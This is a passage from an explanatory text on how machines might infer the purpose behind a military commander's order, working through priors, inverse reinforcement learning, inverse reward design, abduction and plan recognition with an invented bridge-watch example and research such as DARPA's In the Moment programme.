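A subordinate who has served under the same commander for years knows what that commander usually wants from an order. A machine can acquire some of the same knowledge by induction from earlier orders and choices. (Some critics claim that machine learning can do nothing else.)

### Counting earlier orders

Suppose the robots' commander has given 20 earlier orders to watch a place, and somebody recorded the purpose of each afterwards. Twelve were for early warning, like P1, six were to protect something the commander's own forces needed, like P2, and two were deceptions, like P3. Dividing each count by 20 gives that purpose's prior, which is its probability before the robots consider any evidence from the present case. These numbers, like the rest of the example, are invented.

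| Purpose | 20 earlier orders | Prior | Only three earlier orders | Prior with add-one smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (warning) | 12 | 0.6 | 3 | 4/6 |
| P2 (protecting the bridge) | 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| P3 (deception) | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1/6 |

Two of the three purposes favour staying at the bridge, but their combined probability is only 0.4. If a mistake would be equally serious under each purpose, the priors alone favour going to the ford.

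Even if the commander's habits never change and each order is independent of the others, 12 out of 20 orders is compatible with a long-run share for P1 between about 0.4 and 0.8.

The last two columns show a newer commander, who has given only three such orders, all for warning. Simple division would give P1 a probability of 1 and the others 0. New evidence multiplies the prior, so a purpose that starts at 0 stays at 0, and the robots would rule out P2 even if they watched their own column drive up to the bridge. Add-one smoothing avoids this by counting one extra order for each purpose, so P1 gets (3 + 1)/(3 + 3) = 4/6. With 20 orders, smoothing makes little difference, giving 0.57, 0.30 and 0.13.

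However, smoothing only helps purposes that are on the list, so a fourth purpose that nobody has thought of still gets no probability. Somebody also has to decide which earlier orders are similar enough to count. Orders to watch bridges may be about protection more often than orders to watch hills, but if the robots count only orders about bridges, they have fewer cases to learn from.

### Inferring values from choices

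Counting works only if somebody recorded the purposes, but inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, needs only a record of what a person did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and learns by trial and error how to get a high score. The inverse method estimates the reward function from someone's behaviour. Rawat and Rust explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that economists independently developed very similar mathematics to infer people's preferences from their choices over time.

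*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists the method's four inputs: the possible states of the world, the available actions, a model of how actions change the state, and a set of demonstrations. For a commander, the demonstrations would be past decisions, along with what the commander knew when making them. The method also assumes that the person acts roughly rationally, and so is more likely to choose better options.

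The maximum-entropy version, published by Brian Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, turns this assumption into a formula. If R is the total reward of a course of action, then

probability of choosing it = exp(R) / Z

where exp(R) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power R, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over every course of action available. The best option is the most likely, but worse ones keep some probability, so one poor decision does not ruin the estimate. R is usually a weighted sum of features, such as how much warning a position gives or how well it protects the column. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) shows how a program finds the weights. It adjusts them until the features it expects to see in the person's choices match, on average, the features of the choices the person really made.

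Suppose the commander had one spare team on ten occasions and could send it either to watch an unguarded crossing or to escort a column. The commander chose the crossing eight times. If escorting the column has a reward of 0 and watching the crossing has a reward of w, the formula gives the crossing a probability of exp(w) / (exp(w) + 1). This equals the observed frequency of 0.8 when exp(w) is 4, so w is about 1.39. If the commander had chosen the crossing all ten times, the best-fitting w would be infinite. This is the same false certainty that three identical orders produced, so a program needs smoothing here too.

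A machine can use a commander's past orders and choices to estimate what the commander values and how strongly. In a new situation, this estimate is more useful than a record of behaviour to copy. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the rate has varied too little for anyone to predict the effect of a tax cut from past cuts. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated what Danish car owners wanted and used this to predict how owners would behave under taxes the country had never tried. Similarly, if a ford became passable, robots that copied what teams did on earlier watches would stay where they were, but robots that knew what the commander valued could work out what the ford meant for those values.

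Those values are not the purpose of a particular order. A commander who generally cares most about warning may be trying to protect a bridge today. Inverse planning, which means working out the goal behind a single case, also assumes that the commander is roughly rational, but it starts from the details of that case.

### Treating the order as evidence

Orders are also choices, and a commander makes them with a particular situation in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this idea. Designers who write a reward function for a robot think of some situations and forget others. The robot therefore treats the reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

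In one example, an engineer called Alice expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass, and doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may then drive straight through lava. But a reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so the robot can't infer from Alice's silence whether she minds lava.

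The method makes this precise in two steps:

1. The designer is more likely to write a particular objective if pursuing it would give good results, by the designer's true standards, in the situations the designer expected. As before, the probability rises exponentially with how good the results are. A number called β sets how competent the robot takes the designer to be.
2. The robot multiplies the probability of the objective under each possible set of true standards by the prior for those standards, then divides by the total. The result is the posterior, the probability after taking the objective into account.

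We can treat the bridge order as the stated objective and the high river as the situation the commander expected. The ford was too deep to use, so watching the bridge was the right task under P1, P2 and P3, and a competent commander was equally likely to order it under each. Multiplying all three priors by the same number and dividing by the total leaves them at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The order is very good evidence that the commander wanted the bridge watched while the river was high, but it doesn't help a machine infer what to do when the ford opens.

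The result would be different if the ford had already been passable when the commander wrote the order, and the commander had known it. Suppose the probability of ordering a watch on the bridge would then be 0.1 under P1, and 0.8 under P2 or P3. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.06, 0.24 and 0.08. Dividing these by their total of 0.38 gives posteriors of about 0.16, 0.63 and 0.21, so P2 is now the most probable. Because the same words, "watch the bridge until 18:00", support different conclusions depending on the state of the river when the commander wrote them, the robots would need a record of when the order was written and what headquarters knew about the river at the time.

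Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on simulated maps by counting how often the robot ran into lava. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the map the robot later crossed also contained 5% lava. The robot chose the route that scored best under the worst reward function that was still plausible, and in the simple tests it reliably avoided the lava. It did less well when a separate program first sorted the terrain into grass, dirt and target. The robot then had to infer the reward function from routes planned on the sorted terrain, which made it harder to find one that fitted those routes and to estimate the uncertainty.

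Caution worked on these maps because the robot could usually go around the lava, but the bridge case has no similarly safe option. Leaving is a mistake under P2 and P3, and staying is a mistake under P1, so choosing the option with the least bad worst case requires knowing how bad each mistake would be. In one version of the planning method, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. That may be sensible beside lava, but a team that stays put would fail a commander who wanted warning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key in such cases, but robots without a radio cannot ask them.

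### Many goals fit the same behaviour

All these methods face what researchers call the identifiability problem. More than one reward function can explain the same behaviour, so even perfect data may not show which one is right. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour. Only some of the ways they differ from the true one are harmless.

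**Units.** Doubling every reward, or adding ten points to each, doesn't usually change which option is best. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that adding a constant is harmless only if the task's length is fixed or otherwise controlled. A watch that ends at 18:00 meets this condition. If the robots could choose when to finish, ten extra points an hour would give them a reason to keep going.

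Suppose the robots gain five points whenever they reach a certain hill and lose five whenever they leave it. On any route that starts and ends elsewhere, the points cancel out, so the best route stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general form of such changes, called shaping, and shows that no amount of data can rule them out without further assumptions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to a much wider range of settings. Both results assume that the environment's rules stay the same. This assumption matters because two rewards with the same best actions under one set of rules may have different best actions when the rules change, as they did when the river fell.

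**Missing beliefs and constraints.** According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, if a model leaves out a factor that influenced a decision, that factor's effect can end up in the learned reward. For example, a commander might never have posted teams at fords because no team had a vehicle that could get there. A program without data on the vehicles would infer that the commander didn't care about fords.

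People also make mistakes, so a machine that sees only behaviour has to work out how much of it reflects what someone wants and how much reflects how well they pursue it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that no amount of observation can settle this. The paper describes a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

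Suppose a commander always covers the crossing that the enemy is most likely to use. At least three pairs fit:

- The commander wants warning of a crossing and is good at getting it.
- The commander wants the enemy to cross unnoticed and is perfectly bad at arranging it.
- The commander wants nothing in particular and covers crossings out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to single out the first pair. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs to the program for the first pair, one on the reward and one on the planner, gives a program for the second, so the two are almost equally long. The third pair needs little more than a list of what the commander does, which puts it among the shortest of all. Their argument that the sensible pair is longer than this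 is weaker, a conjecture based on how much detail it takes to describe human biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The measure also depends on the programming language, and one can always invent a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann rule out these languages as unreasonable, but admit that nobody has settled what a reasonable language is. A defender of simplicity could therefore dispute the result, but would have to justify choosing one language without already assuming what people want.

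### Which assumptions are enough?

People infer one another's wishes all the time and largely agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations, such as what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and do not consider the problem hopeless, since a machine could have them too. Many of the assumptions that apply in an army are easy to state. For example, an officer who has passed selection and training does not secretly want the enemy to win, and generally chooses means that suit the end. This rules out the second pair above and makes the third unlikely.

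Other ambiguities call for different assumptions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* shows that behaviour can reveal a reward up to an added constant if the reward depends only on the state of the world, not on the action taken, and actions affect the state in suitably varied ways. A commander with such a reward would care only about who is where at 18:00, not how they got there. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) lets rewards depend on actions too, by recovering them relative to a fixed reference point. A person still has to supply that point.

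A machine can also learn more by watching a commander act under different conditions. It cannot tell P1 from P2 if it sees only orders given when rivers are high, but a few orders given beside passable fords might be enough to distinguish them. A commander who keeps sending teams to the open ford probably wants warning. P3 would still be hard to tell from P2, which it is meant to resemble.

None of the 2025 and 2026 results on recovering rewards answers Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because all of them assume that the person is close to rational. This normative assumption about the planner is reasonable for most commanders most of the time, but it means that a machine will mistake a consistent error for a preference. If a commander consistently underestimates how long teams take to move, so that they arrive after the enemy, the machine will infer that the commander does not much care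 about early warning.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, relax the assumption to cover people who make mistakes at first but improve. They prove that some methods can infer such a learner's preferences under certain conditions, and that no guarantee is possible under others. The relaxed assumption suits a newly promoted commander better than the usual one, but it still requires the commander to improve.

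### In the Moment

In the Moment is the largest attempt to make military AI decide as a particular person would. When DARPA (2022), the research agency of the U.S. Department of Defense, announced the programme, it observed that two experienced leaders may reasonably make different decisions in the same situation. It chose battlefield triage, deciding which casualties to treat first, as the test.

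DARPA contracted Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to measure how people decide, Kitware and Parallax to build systems that decide the same way, and CACI to run the evaluation (DARPA, 2023). *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) lists a further aim of producing a numerical score for how closely a system matches a person.

The researchers describe a person by a few attributes. In *ALIGN* (2025), a paper on one of the systems, these include fairness, risk aversion and moral desert, which is how much a patient's own conduct should count. In one test case, a thief is badly injured and a person who tried to stop him is less badly injured. The unadjusted system treats the thief first because his injuries are more serious, but when set to give great weight to moral desert, it treats the other person first. Another attribute, protocol focus, is closely related to the problem at the bridge.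 Someone low in protocol focus, as *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) defines it, may break a rule that "was not meant to apply to that particular situation".

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how Soar Technology measured decision attributes. Participants answered a series of difficult triage questions, each designed to bring out one attribute, such as the weight they gave to saving as many lives as possible. The researchers turned each person's answers into a probability distribution, which shows both the person's average position and how consistent they are. They did the same for each AI system and scored how much the two distributions overlapped. Participants then saw decisions without knowing whether a person or a machine had made them, and rated how much they trusted the decision-maker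 and how willing they were to delegate to it.

The first proper test, with 32 participants, found no significant link between alignment and trust. When the researchers clarified the questions and tried again, alignment predicted trust and delegation for the attribute about saving lives, but not for one about patients' later quality of life. After they rescored the same data with a new method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. Changing the scoring after seeing the results makes a chance positive finding more likely, so the rescored result needs confirming in a new sample.

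*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of undated slides by McVay and colleagues, describes a later evaluation with 64 military medical participants. The evaluators assessed each participant, then showed them decisions from a closely aligned system, a poorly aligned one and an unadjusted baseline. Participants trusted the better-aligned systems more, but the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.23, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. When they had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. That matches the target for the programme's second phase, which Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes as raising this preference from 60% to 85%. The weak correlations and the strong preference are compatible, because people can often choose a system that they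 trust only slightly more. The slides have not been peer reviewed, and their authors include staff of the companies that built and measured the systems.

British researchers used the programme's methods in trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a news story from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes the design but gives no results.

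In the Moment shows that a machine can imitate some stable differences between people well enough for those people to notice the likeness and prefer it. In Pigeau and McCann's terms, it measured part of the personal layer of implicit intent. It did not test whether a machine can work out an unstated purpose, because everyone in a triage exercise knows the purpose is to care for casualties. A similar profile of the bridge commander might show how much risk they accept to protect a column, but it would not show whether a column is coming.

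### Why commanders are hard to learn from

In the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers estimated the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips. A commander may leave only a few dozen comparable orders. The commander's answers to hypothetical questions, like those used in triage studies, could add to this data. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per person for each scenario, although they used far fewer in their experiments. A commander could probably answer that many before an operation. The answers might not match what the commander does under pressure, but McVay and colleagues found that such assessments predicted how people approached triage in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise.

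Commanders also change posts, and a profile of one is little help in predicting what the next will want. For a new commander, a machine could start from what other officers of the same army have usually wanted, instead of from one imaginary order per purpose. It could then adjust as real orders arrive. Cohn and colleagues' rescoring method similarly compares a person's few answers with those of a larger group.

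A single commander's preferences may also change, for instance after losing a column at an unguarded bridge. Such a change is hard to distinguish from a steady preference that leads to different choices in different circumstances. Cohn and colleagues give the example of a medic who wants to save as many lives as possible, and so treats the patients with the best chances first and turns to the critical ones once enough of the others are safe. A program given only the later choices would infer the medic's values incorrectly.

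New situations are the hardest case, and armies write down the intent to cover them. Suppose nothing like the ford happened on the 20 watches that the priors at the bridge come from. The priors may still be a fair guide to what this commander usually wants from a watch. But they would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for any bridge and any finishing time, so they leave out everything specific to this order.

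## How can a machine reason from the situation back to the purpose of an order?

Suppose the robots notice during the watch that several of their own side's fuel trucks are parked behind the bridge. A column about to cross would need fuel, so the trucks seem to be evidence for P2 (protecting the bridge). But the trucks may have stopped there for an unrelated reason, and a commander staging a deception might want them to be seen. The robots' priors of 0.6 for P1 (warning), 0.3 for P2 and 0.1 for P3 (deception) come from the commander's earlier orders, which contain nothing about trucks.

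Computer scientists have developed two main ways to infer a purpose from such an observation. One is to find assumptions that would logically explain the observation. The other is to estimate, for each possible purpose, how likely a reasonable commander with that purpose would have been to put the trucks there.

### Abduction as a search for assumptions

In logic-based abduction, a programmer gives the machine a background theory (what it knows), an observation, and a list of hypotheses it may assume. Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction*, define an explanation as a set of these hypotheses that passes two tests:

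1. **Consistency:** the hypotheses and the background theory can all be true together.
2. **Entailment:** if they are all true, the observation must be true as well.

Their example is a sailor called Pedro, who finds nobody out for the usual Wednesday race. He knows that there is no Wednesday race in calm or stormy weather. Two explanations pass both tests: it is Wednesday and calm, or it is Wednesday and stormy. Either would still pass with rain added, but the rain isn't needed to explain the missing race, so programs usually keep only minimal explanations, from which nothing can be removed. Wednesday appears in both, which makes it necessary. Calm and storm each appear in only one, so they show where the explanations differ. Schmidt and colleagues call such hypotheses facets.

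In the bridge example, the background theory could include the rule that a commander who wants to protect a bridge (P2) orders a watch on it, with similar rules for P1 and P3. The order alone then has three minimal explanations, one for each purpose. If the robots must also explain the trucks, P2 may still be enough, provided the theory includes a rule that a column's fuel waits near its crossing. P1 needs an extra assumption, such as that the trucks stopped there for unrelated reasons. P3 also needs one, perhaps that the commander is using the trucks in the deception.

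All three purposes remain possible, because logic only separates sets of assumptions that explain the observation from sets that don't. To rank them, a programmer can give each assumption a numerical penalty and have the machine look for the explanation with the lowest total. Jerry Hobbs and Mark Stickel built a system of this kind in the 1980s. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, objected that nobody knew how to set the penalties automatically or had a theoretical basis for adding them. Probability can provide that basis, though someone still has to supply the probabilities. If each penalty is minus the logarithm of an assumption's probability, and the assumptions are independent, then adding penalties is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, and the explanation with the lowest total is the most probable one.

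Kautz also pointed out that entailment is a very strict test. If a person walks to a particular supermarket, wanting food explains why they went to some supermarket, but it doesn't entail that they chose this one or that they walked instead of driving. In the same way, a column would explain why fuel is near the bridge, but not why these trucks are in this spot. The machine must be able to assume such details. If it can assume too much, though, it can account for the trucks merely by assuming that somebody parked them there.

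### How hard the search is

A machine with three hypotheses has only eight combinations to consider, counting the empty one, but with 30 hypotheses it has more than a billion. In *The computational complexity of abduction* (1991), Tom Bylander and colleagues proved that finding the most plausible combination that explains all the data is NP-hard in general. No known method therefore solves every such problem quickly as the problems grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

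Bylander and colleagues traced the difficulty of abduction to three main causes. Some hypotheses are incompatible with each other. Some cancel each other's effects, as when rain suppresses the dust that robots expect an approaching column to raise. And the machine has to find the most plausible explanation, which may be harder than finding just any explanation. They also identified a restricted class of problems that a machine can solve efficiently.

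Abduction is generally harder than deduction. *Compilability of Abduction* gives an intuitive reason, which is that even checking a proposed explanation requires one test for consistency and another for entailment. This checking can itself be a hard problem, whereas a completed Sudoku is easy to check however long it took to solve. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob made this precise in 1995 by placing the general problem on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of problems by difficulty in which NP is on the first level.

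Simpler background theories can make abduction easier. *What Makes Propositional Abduction Tractable*, by Nordh and Zanuttini (2008), classifies abduction problems by the kinds of statement allowed in the theory, the hypotheses and the observation, and some combinations are easy to solve. The difficulty also depends on the question. For some theories made of simple if-then rules, a machine can quickly find out whether any explanation exists, but finding out whether any explanation contains a particular hypothesis is NP-hard. The robots would face the harder question if they had to work out whether the order could be part of a deception.

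These results describe the worst cases. Bylander and colleagues note that a slow method may be fast enough for a small problem, and Schmidt and colleagues consider the basic questions hard but within reach of modern solvers. Counting or listing every explanation takes much more computation. Schmidt and colleagues prove that deciding whether two sufficiently different explanations exist is NP-hard, even when every rule has the form "if x, then y". This difficulty matters to a subordinate, who needs to know whether the order has a second reading that calls for a different action.

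This would not be a problem for the robots with three purposes and a few facts about trucks, but it would be if they had to explain the movements of a whole division. At the bridge, the difficulty is finding a source for the costs and the hypotheses.

### Recognising a plan from a few of its steps

Goal recognition means working out an agent's goal from its observed actions. Henry Kautz and James Allen published an influential general theory of it in 1986, which Kautz developed in his 1991 chapter. He uses an older distinction between intended recognition, in which the agent arranges its actions to make its intentions clear, and keyhole recognition, in which it doesn't. The bridge order calls for intended recognition because the commander wrote it for the robots, but the trucks call for keyhole recognition because whoever parked them wasn't trying to inform the robots.

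In Kautz's example, a program has a library of four activities: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. It observes somebody getting a gun. Only hunting and robbing a bank involve a gun, and the program assumes that every action belongs to some activity in the library, so it deduces that the person is doing one or the other. Then the person goes to a bank. The program also assumes that people are doing as few things as possible, so it concludes that the person is robbing the bank rather than both hunting and cashing a cheque. If it learns that there is no robbery, it concludes that the person is doing both.

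This turns abduction into deduction by adding assumptions. The program's conclusion follows from them, but the assumptions are doubtful. In a town with many hunters and few bank robbers, two ordinary errands are a better guess than one robbery, even though the robbery is the simpler explanation. Kautz acknowledged that probabilistic methods have a major advantage here because they can account for how common each plan is. He also limited his method to stereotyped behaviour, where a designer can list in advance every way of achieving a goal.

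*Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), by Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner, removed the need for a library of plans. It treats both planning and plan recognition as abduction, in that a planner looks for a plan that accounts for a goal and a recogniser looks for a goal that accounts for part of a plan. Ramírez and Geffner therefore used an ordinary planning program to construct plans for every candidate goal from a description of each possible action's requirements and effects. A goal explained the observations if an optimal plan for it included them. This test was too strict, because a single wasted step could eliminate the true goal.

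### Comparing the cost of plans

A year later, Ramírez and Geffner replaced the strict test with a probability in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*. For each goal G and observation O, a planner finds the lowest-cost plan for G that fits O and the lowest-cost plan for G that avoids it. D is the cost of the second plan minus the cost of the first. If D is high, somebody pursuing G would have needed a much costlier plan to avoid doing what the observer saw.

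The method assumes that cheaper plans are more likely than expensive ones. It makes the probability of O proportional to exp(-b × cost of fitting), and the probability that O does not happen proportional to exp(-b × cost of avoiding). Since the two must add up to 1, dividing the first by their sum gives

P(O|G) = 1 / (1 + exp(-b D))

P(O|G) is the likelihood, the probability of the observation if the goal is G. The positive number b sets how strongly the agent prefers efficient plans. The likelihood is 0.5 when D is 0, approaches 1 as D rises, and approaches 0 as D falls.

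Ramírez and Geffner use a small example to show why it matters how many extra steps an agent would need to avoid the observed action. An agent that can move only up, down or sideways on a grid takes its first step up. One possible goal is straight ahead, and the other two are ahead to the left and ahead to the right. A first step up lies on a shortest route to all three, so the 2009 method cannot distinguish them. But an agent heading for one of the side goals could have started sideways without lengthening its route, so D is 0 for those goals. An agent heading straight ahead would have had to sidestep and come back, which adds two steps. D is therefore 2 for the goal straight ahead, which becomes more likely than the others.

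In a longer example, the agent takes a roundabout route across an 11 by 11 grid to goal E, one of six possible goals. Its movements don't fit a shortest path to any of the six, so the 2009 method rules out all of them, including E. The newer method favours A, B and C up to the third step, C and D after the seventh, and E alone after the eleventh.

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six sets of problems, treating all candidate goals as equally likely at the start. In one set, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words, and the program was given some or all of its moves. With 10% of the moves, the right word was always among those ranked most likely, but about six words tied for first place. The average fell to 2.2 words with half the moves and 1.1 with all of them. Each candidate word requires two plans, so the program had to solve 40 planning problems per puzzle. This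 took about 20 to 35 minutes with a planner that always finds an optimal plan, and under a minute with one that stopped at its first solution. With the faster planner, the right word was never among those ranked most likely when the program had 10% of the moves, and was among them 73% of the time when it had all the moves.

Cognitive scientists call the same idea inverse planning. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum published a version in 2009 that can handle actions with uncertain results. According to Ramírez and Geffner, it has to calculate the value of every action in every state for every goal, and it needs an unbroken record of the agent's actions from the start. Their own method tolerates gaps, which is a considerable advantage for robots at a bridge that see only fragments of what their commander is doing.

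### The fuel trucks

To apply the formula at the bridge, the robots treat the commander as the agent and the parked trucks as the observation. A planner calculates how many hours of work each purpose would take the commander's units with the trucks behind the bridge and without them. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the example.

Under P1, the trucks don't help the commander get a warning, and bringing them adds seven hours. Under P2, leaving them out adds three hours, because the column would have to refuel elsewhere. Under P3, the trucks help the deception, but cheaper props such as road markings would work nearly as well. With b = 0.3, the results are as follows.

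| Purpose | Prior | Cost with trucks | Cost without trucks | D | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (warning) | 0.6 | 17 | 10 | -7 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| P2 (protecting the bridge) | 0.3 | 20 | 23 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| P3 (deception) | 0.1 | 14.6 | 10 | -4.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

For example, exp(-0.3 × -7) is about 8.2 for P1, so the likelihood is 1/9.2, or roughly 0.1. Dividing each number in the next-to-last column by the column's total, 0.29, gives the posterior.

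The most probable purpose has changed from P1 to P2. The two purposes that favour staying at the bridge now have a combined probability of 0.79, up from 0.4. The situation has given the robots information about this order that they could not have got from the commander's past orders.

But the result depends on numbers that somebody chose. If b is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the robots expect the commander to be less careful about costs, so the trucks are weaker evidence of the purpose. P1 then keeps a narrow lead, with 0.49 to P2's 0.42. The costs matter just as much. If the trucks had nowhere better to wait, parking them behind the bridge would cost nothing under P1. D would then be 0, the likelihood would be 0.5, and P1 would lead again with 0.57. To estimate this cost correctly, the robots would need to know about demands on fuel trucks elsewhere, which they cannot see from the bridge.

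If a commander were willing to put as many resources into a false column as into a real one, P3 would have the same D as P2, and therefore the same likelihood. Both purposes would become more probable, but P2 would remain three times as probable as P3, as it was before the robots saw any trucks.

The formula is an approximation because it compares only the best plan that fits the observation with the best plan that doesn't, and ignores how many plans of each kind there are. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of a goal with four equally good plans, only one of which fits the observation. The formula assigns the observation a probability of a half, when a quarter would be more natural. There may be many equally good places to leave fuel for a column, so the likelihood of 0.7 under P2 could be too high. The method also assumes that the results of actions are certain and that both the agent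 and the observer know the full starting situation, neither of which is safe to assume on a battlefield.

It does deal well with evidence that arrives in pieces. If the robots see the trucks and then engineers marking the road, they shouldn't multiply in a second likelihood as if the two sightings were independent, because one decision to send a column would produce both. Ramírez and Geffner's planner avoids this by scoring plans that fit the whole sequence of observations.

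### The Autonomous Squad Member

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory led a project to build a robot that would infer the purposes of the soldiers around it. *Goal Reasoning for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Gillespie, Molineaux and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot that accompanies a squad on reconnaissance. Its teammates have no time to type updates to it once shooting starts, so it has to work out what is happening from what it sees and overhears. The robot runs five programs in a repeating cycle.

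The first program turns overheard speech into statements. From "man down", for example, it derives that there is a person, that the person is on the robot's team, and that the person is injured. Its grammar covers only phrases likely to be used on such a mission.

The second program, a modified version of an algorithm called DiscoverHistory, does the abduction. It keeps a running account of who has done what and checks each new observation against it. When an observation doesn't fit, the program tries every available repair: adding or removing an event, assuming something about the starting situation, settling the order of two events, or matching an unknown person to a known one. It stops once it has found a set number of explanations with no serious inconsistencies.

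**Plan recognition.** The third program takes the actions from the most plausible explanation and compares them with a library of known plans, each stored with its goal. It chooses the closest match, so it can still work when some actions are missing or mislabelled. For example, if two soldiers follow a third along a route, the program infers that all three are investigating the route.

**The robot's own goal.** The fourth program was meant to choose a goal for the robot that suited its teammates' goals, but in 2015 the robot still had one fixed goal. Gillespie and colleagues planned to start with rules from a military expert, because a robot that learned its own rules might switch to the wrong goal and endanger the mission. They also wanted the program to track changes in the teammates' goals over time. If a scout took on a goal that normally belongs to the squad leader, the robot could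 infer that something had happened to the leader.

**Planning.** The fifth program works out how to achieve whatever goal the robot has, and plans again if the situation changes.

The team demonstrated the system in one scripted scenario, in which a sniper interrupts a squad moving between checkpoints. The robot already believed that an unknown person had fired towards one of its teammates. Then another teammate called out "man down". The explanation program could not account for the injury, so it produced two hypotheses. Either somebody had just been shot, or somebody had been injured from the start and the teammate was only now mentioning it.

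The plan recogniser did not immediately detect that the squad's goals had changed. After further observations, including a soldier taking cover by a tree, it correctly inferred that an enemy was sniping at the team and that two team members had stopped investigating the route in order to respond.

This shows only that the parts can work together on a case their designers had prepared. Gillespie and colleagues planned a later formal study to measure how often each part was right, and to replace the explanation program with a simpler deductive reasoner. That comparison would have shown how much the abduction contributes. Some of the same researchers later tested a different system that reasons about its goals, which controls drones in simulated air combat. In *A Goal Reasoning Agent for Controlling UAVs in Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat*, Floyd, Karneeb and colleagues (2017) removed parts of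 this system in turn and found that it needed all of them to perform at its best. This is some evidence for the general design, but not for the squad robot in particular.

The bridge robots would have a harder task. A robot with a squad under fire has plenty to observe, and soldiers running for cover have an obvious purpose. The bridge commander is out of sight, and the robots have only an order and some trucks to reason from. The squad robot's design would also cause a problem at the bridge, because it generates several explanations but passes only the most plausible to its plan recogniser. If the bridge robots did the same, they would treat P2 as settled after seeing the trucks and ignore the roughly one-in-five chance that P1 was correct.

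### When the true purpose is not on the list

All these methods choose among purposes that somebody has already listed. Suppose the commander's real purpose is a fourth one, to protect the trucks, which are a refuelling point for units staying on this side of the river. While the river was high, an enemy could reach the trucks only over the bridge, so the commander ordered a watch there. Now that the ford is passable, the team should fall back to the trucks and guard against an attack from either direction, but none of P1, P2 and P3 would lead it to do that.

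Next, the robots watch the drivers dig the trucks in and cover them with camouflage nets. This is expected at a refuelling point, but it makes little sense if a column is about to cross, and even less if the commander wants the enemy to see the trucks. If the probability of digging in is 0.05 under P2, and 0.01 under P1 and P3, multiplying by the current probabilities of 0.72, 0.21 and 0.07 gives 0.036, 0.0021 and 0.0007. Dividing by their total gives P2 a probability of 0.93.

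So an observation that fits none of the three purposes has made the robots more confident in one of them. The division at the end makes the probabilities add up to 1 however badly the purposes explain the evidence, and P2 gained because it explained the evidence less badly than the other two.

Kautz's program assumed that its plan library was complete, and he noted that a probabilistic analysis makes the same assumption when it treats its list of hypotheses as exhaustive. According to *Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy* (1990), most such systems "simply fail" when they meet a plan that isn't in their library. A probabilistic system may be more dangerous, since it can fail while reporting 93% confidence.

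The total before the division, here about 0.04, is the probability that the robots gave to the digging before they saw it. A low total may mean that something is missing from the list, but the robots would need to know what totals are normal for that kind of observation, because almost any detailed observation is improbable. For example, the chance of seeing exactly these trucks in exactly this order is tiny under every purpose, including the true one.

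Another remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose the robots had given it 0.05 after seeing the trucks, and guessed that digging in had a probability of 0.5 given that purpose. The probability of "something else" would then rise to 0.40 and P2's would fall to 0.55, leaving the robots more reasonably unsure. But the 0.5 is only a guess, because the formula needs the cost of a plan, and a planner cannot work that out for an unspecified purpose. The robots also cannot decide what to do from "something else" alone.

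### Where the candidates come from

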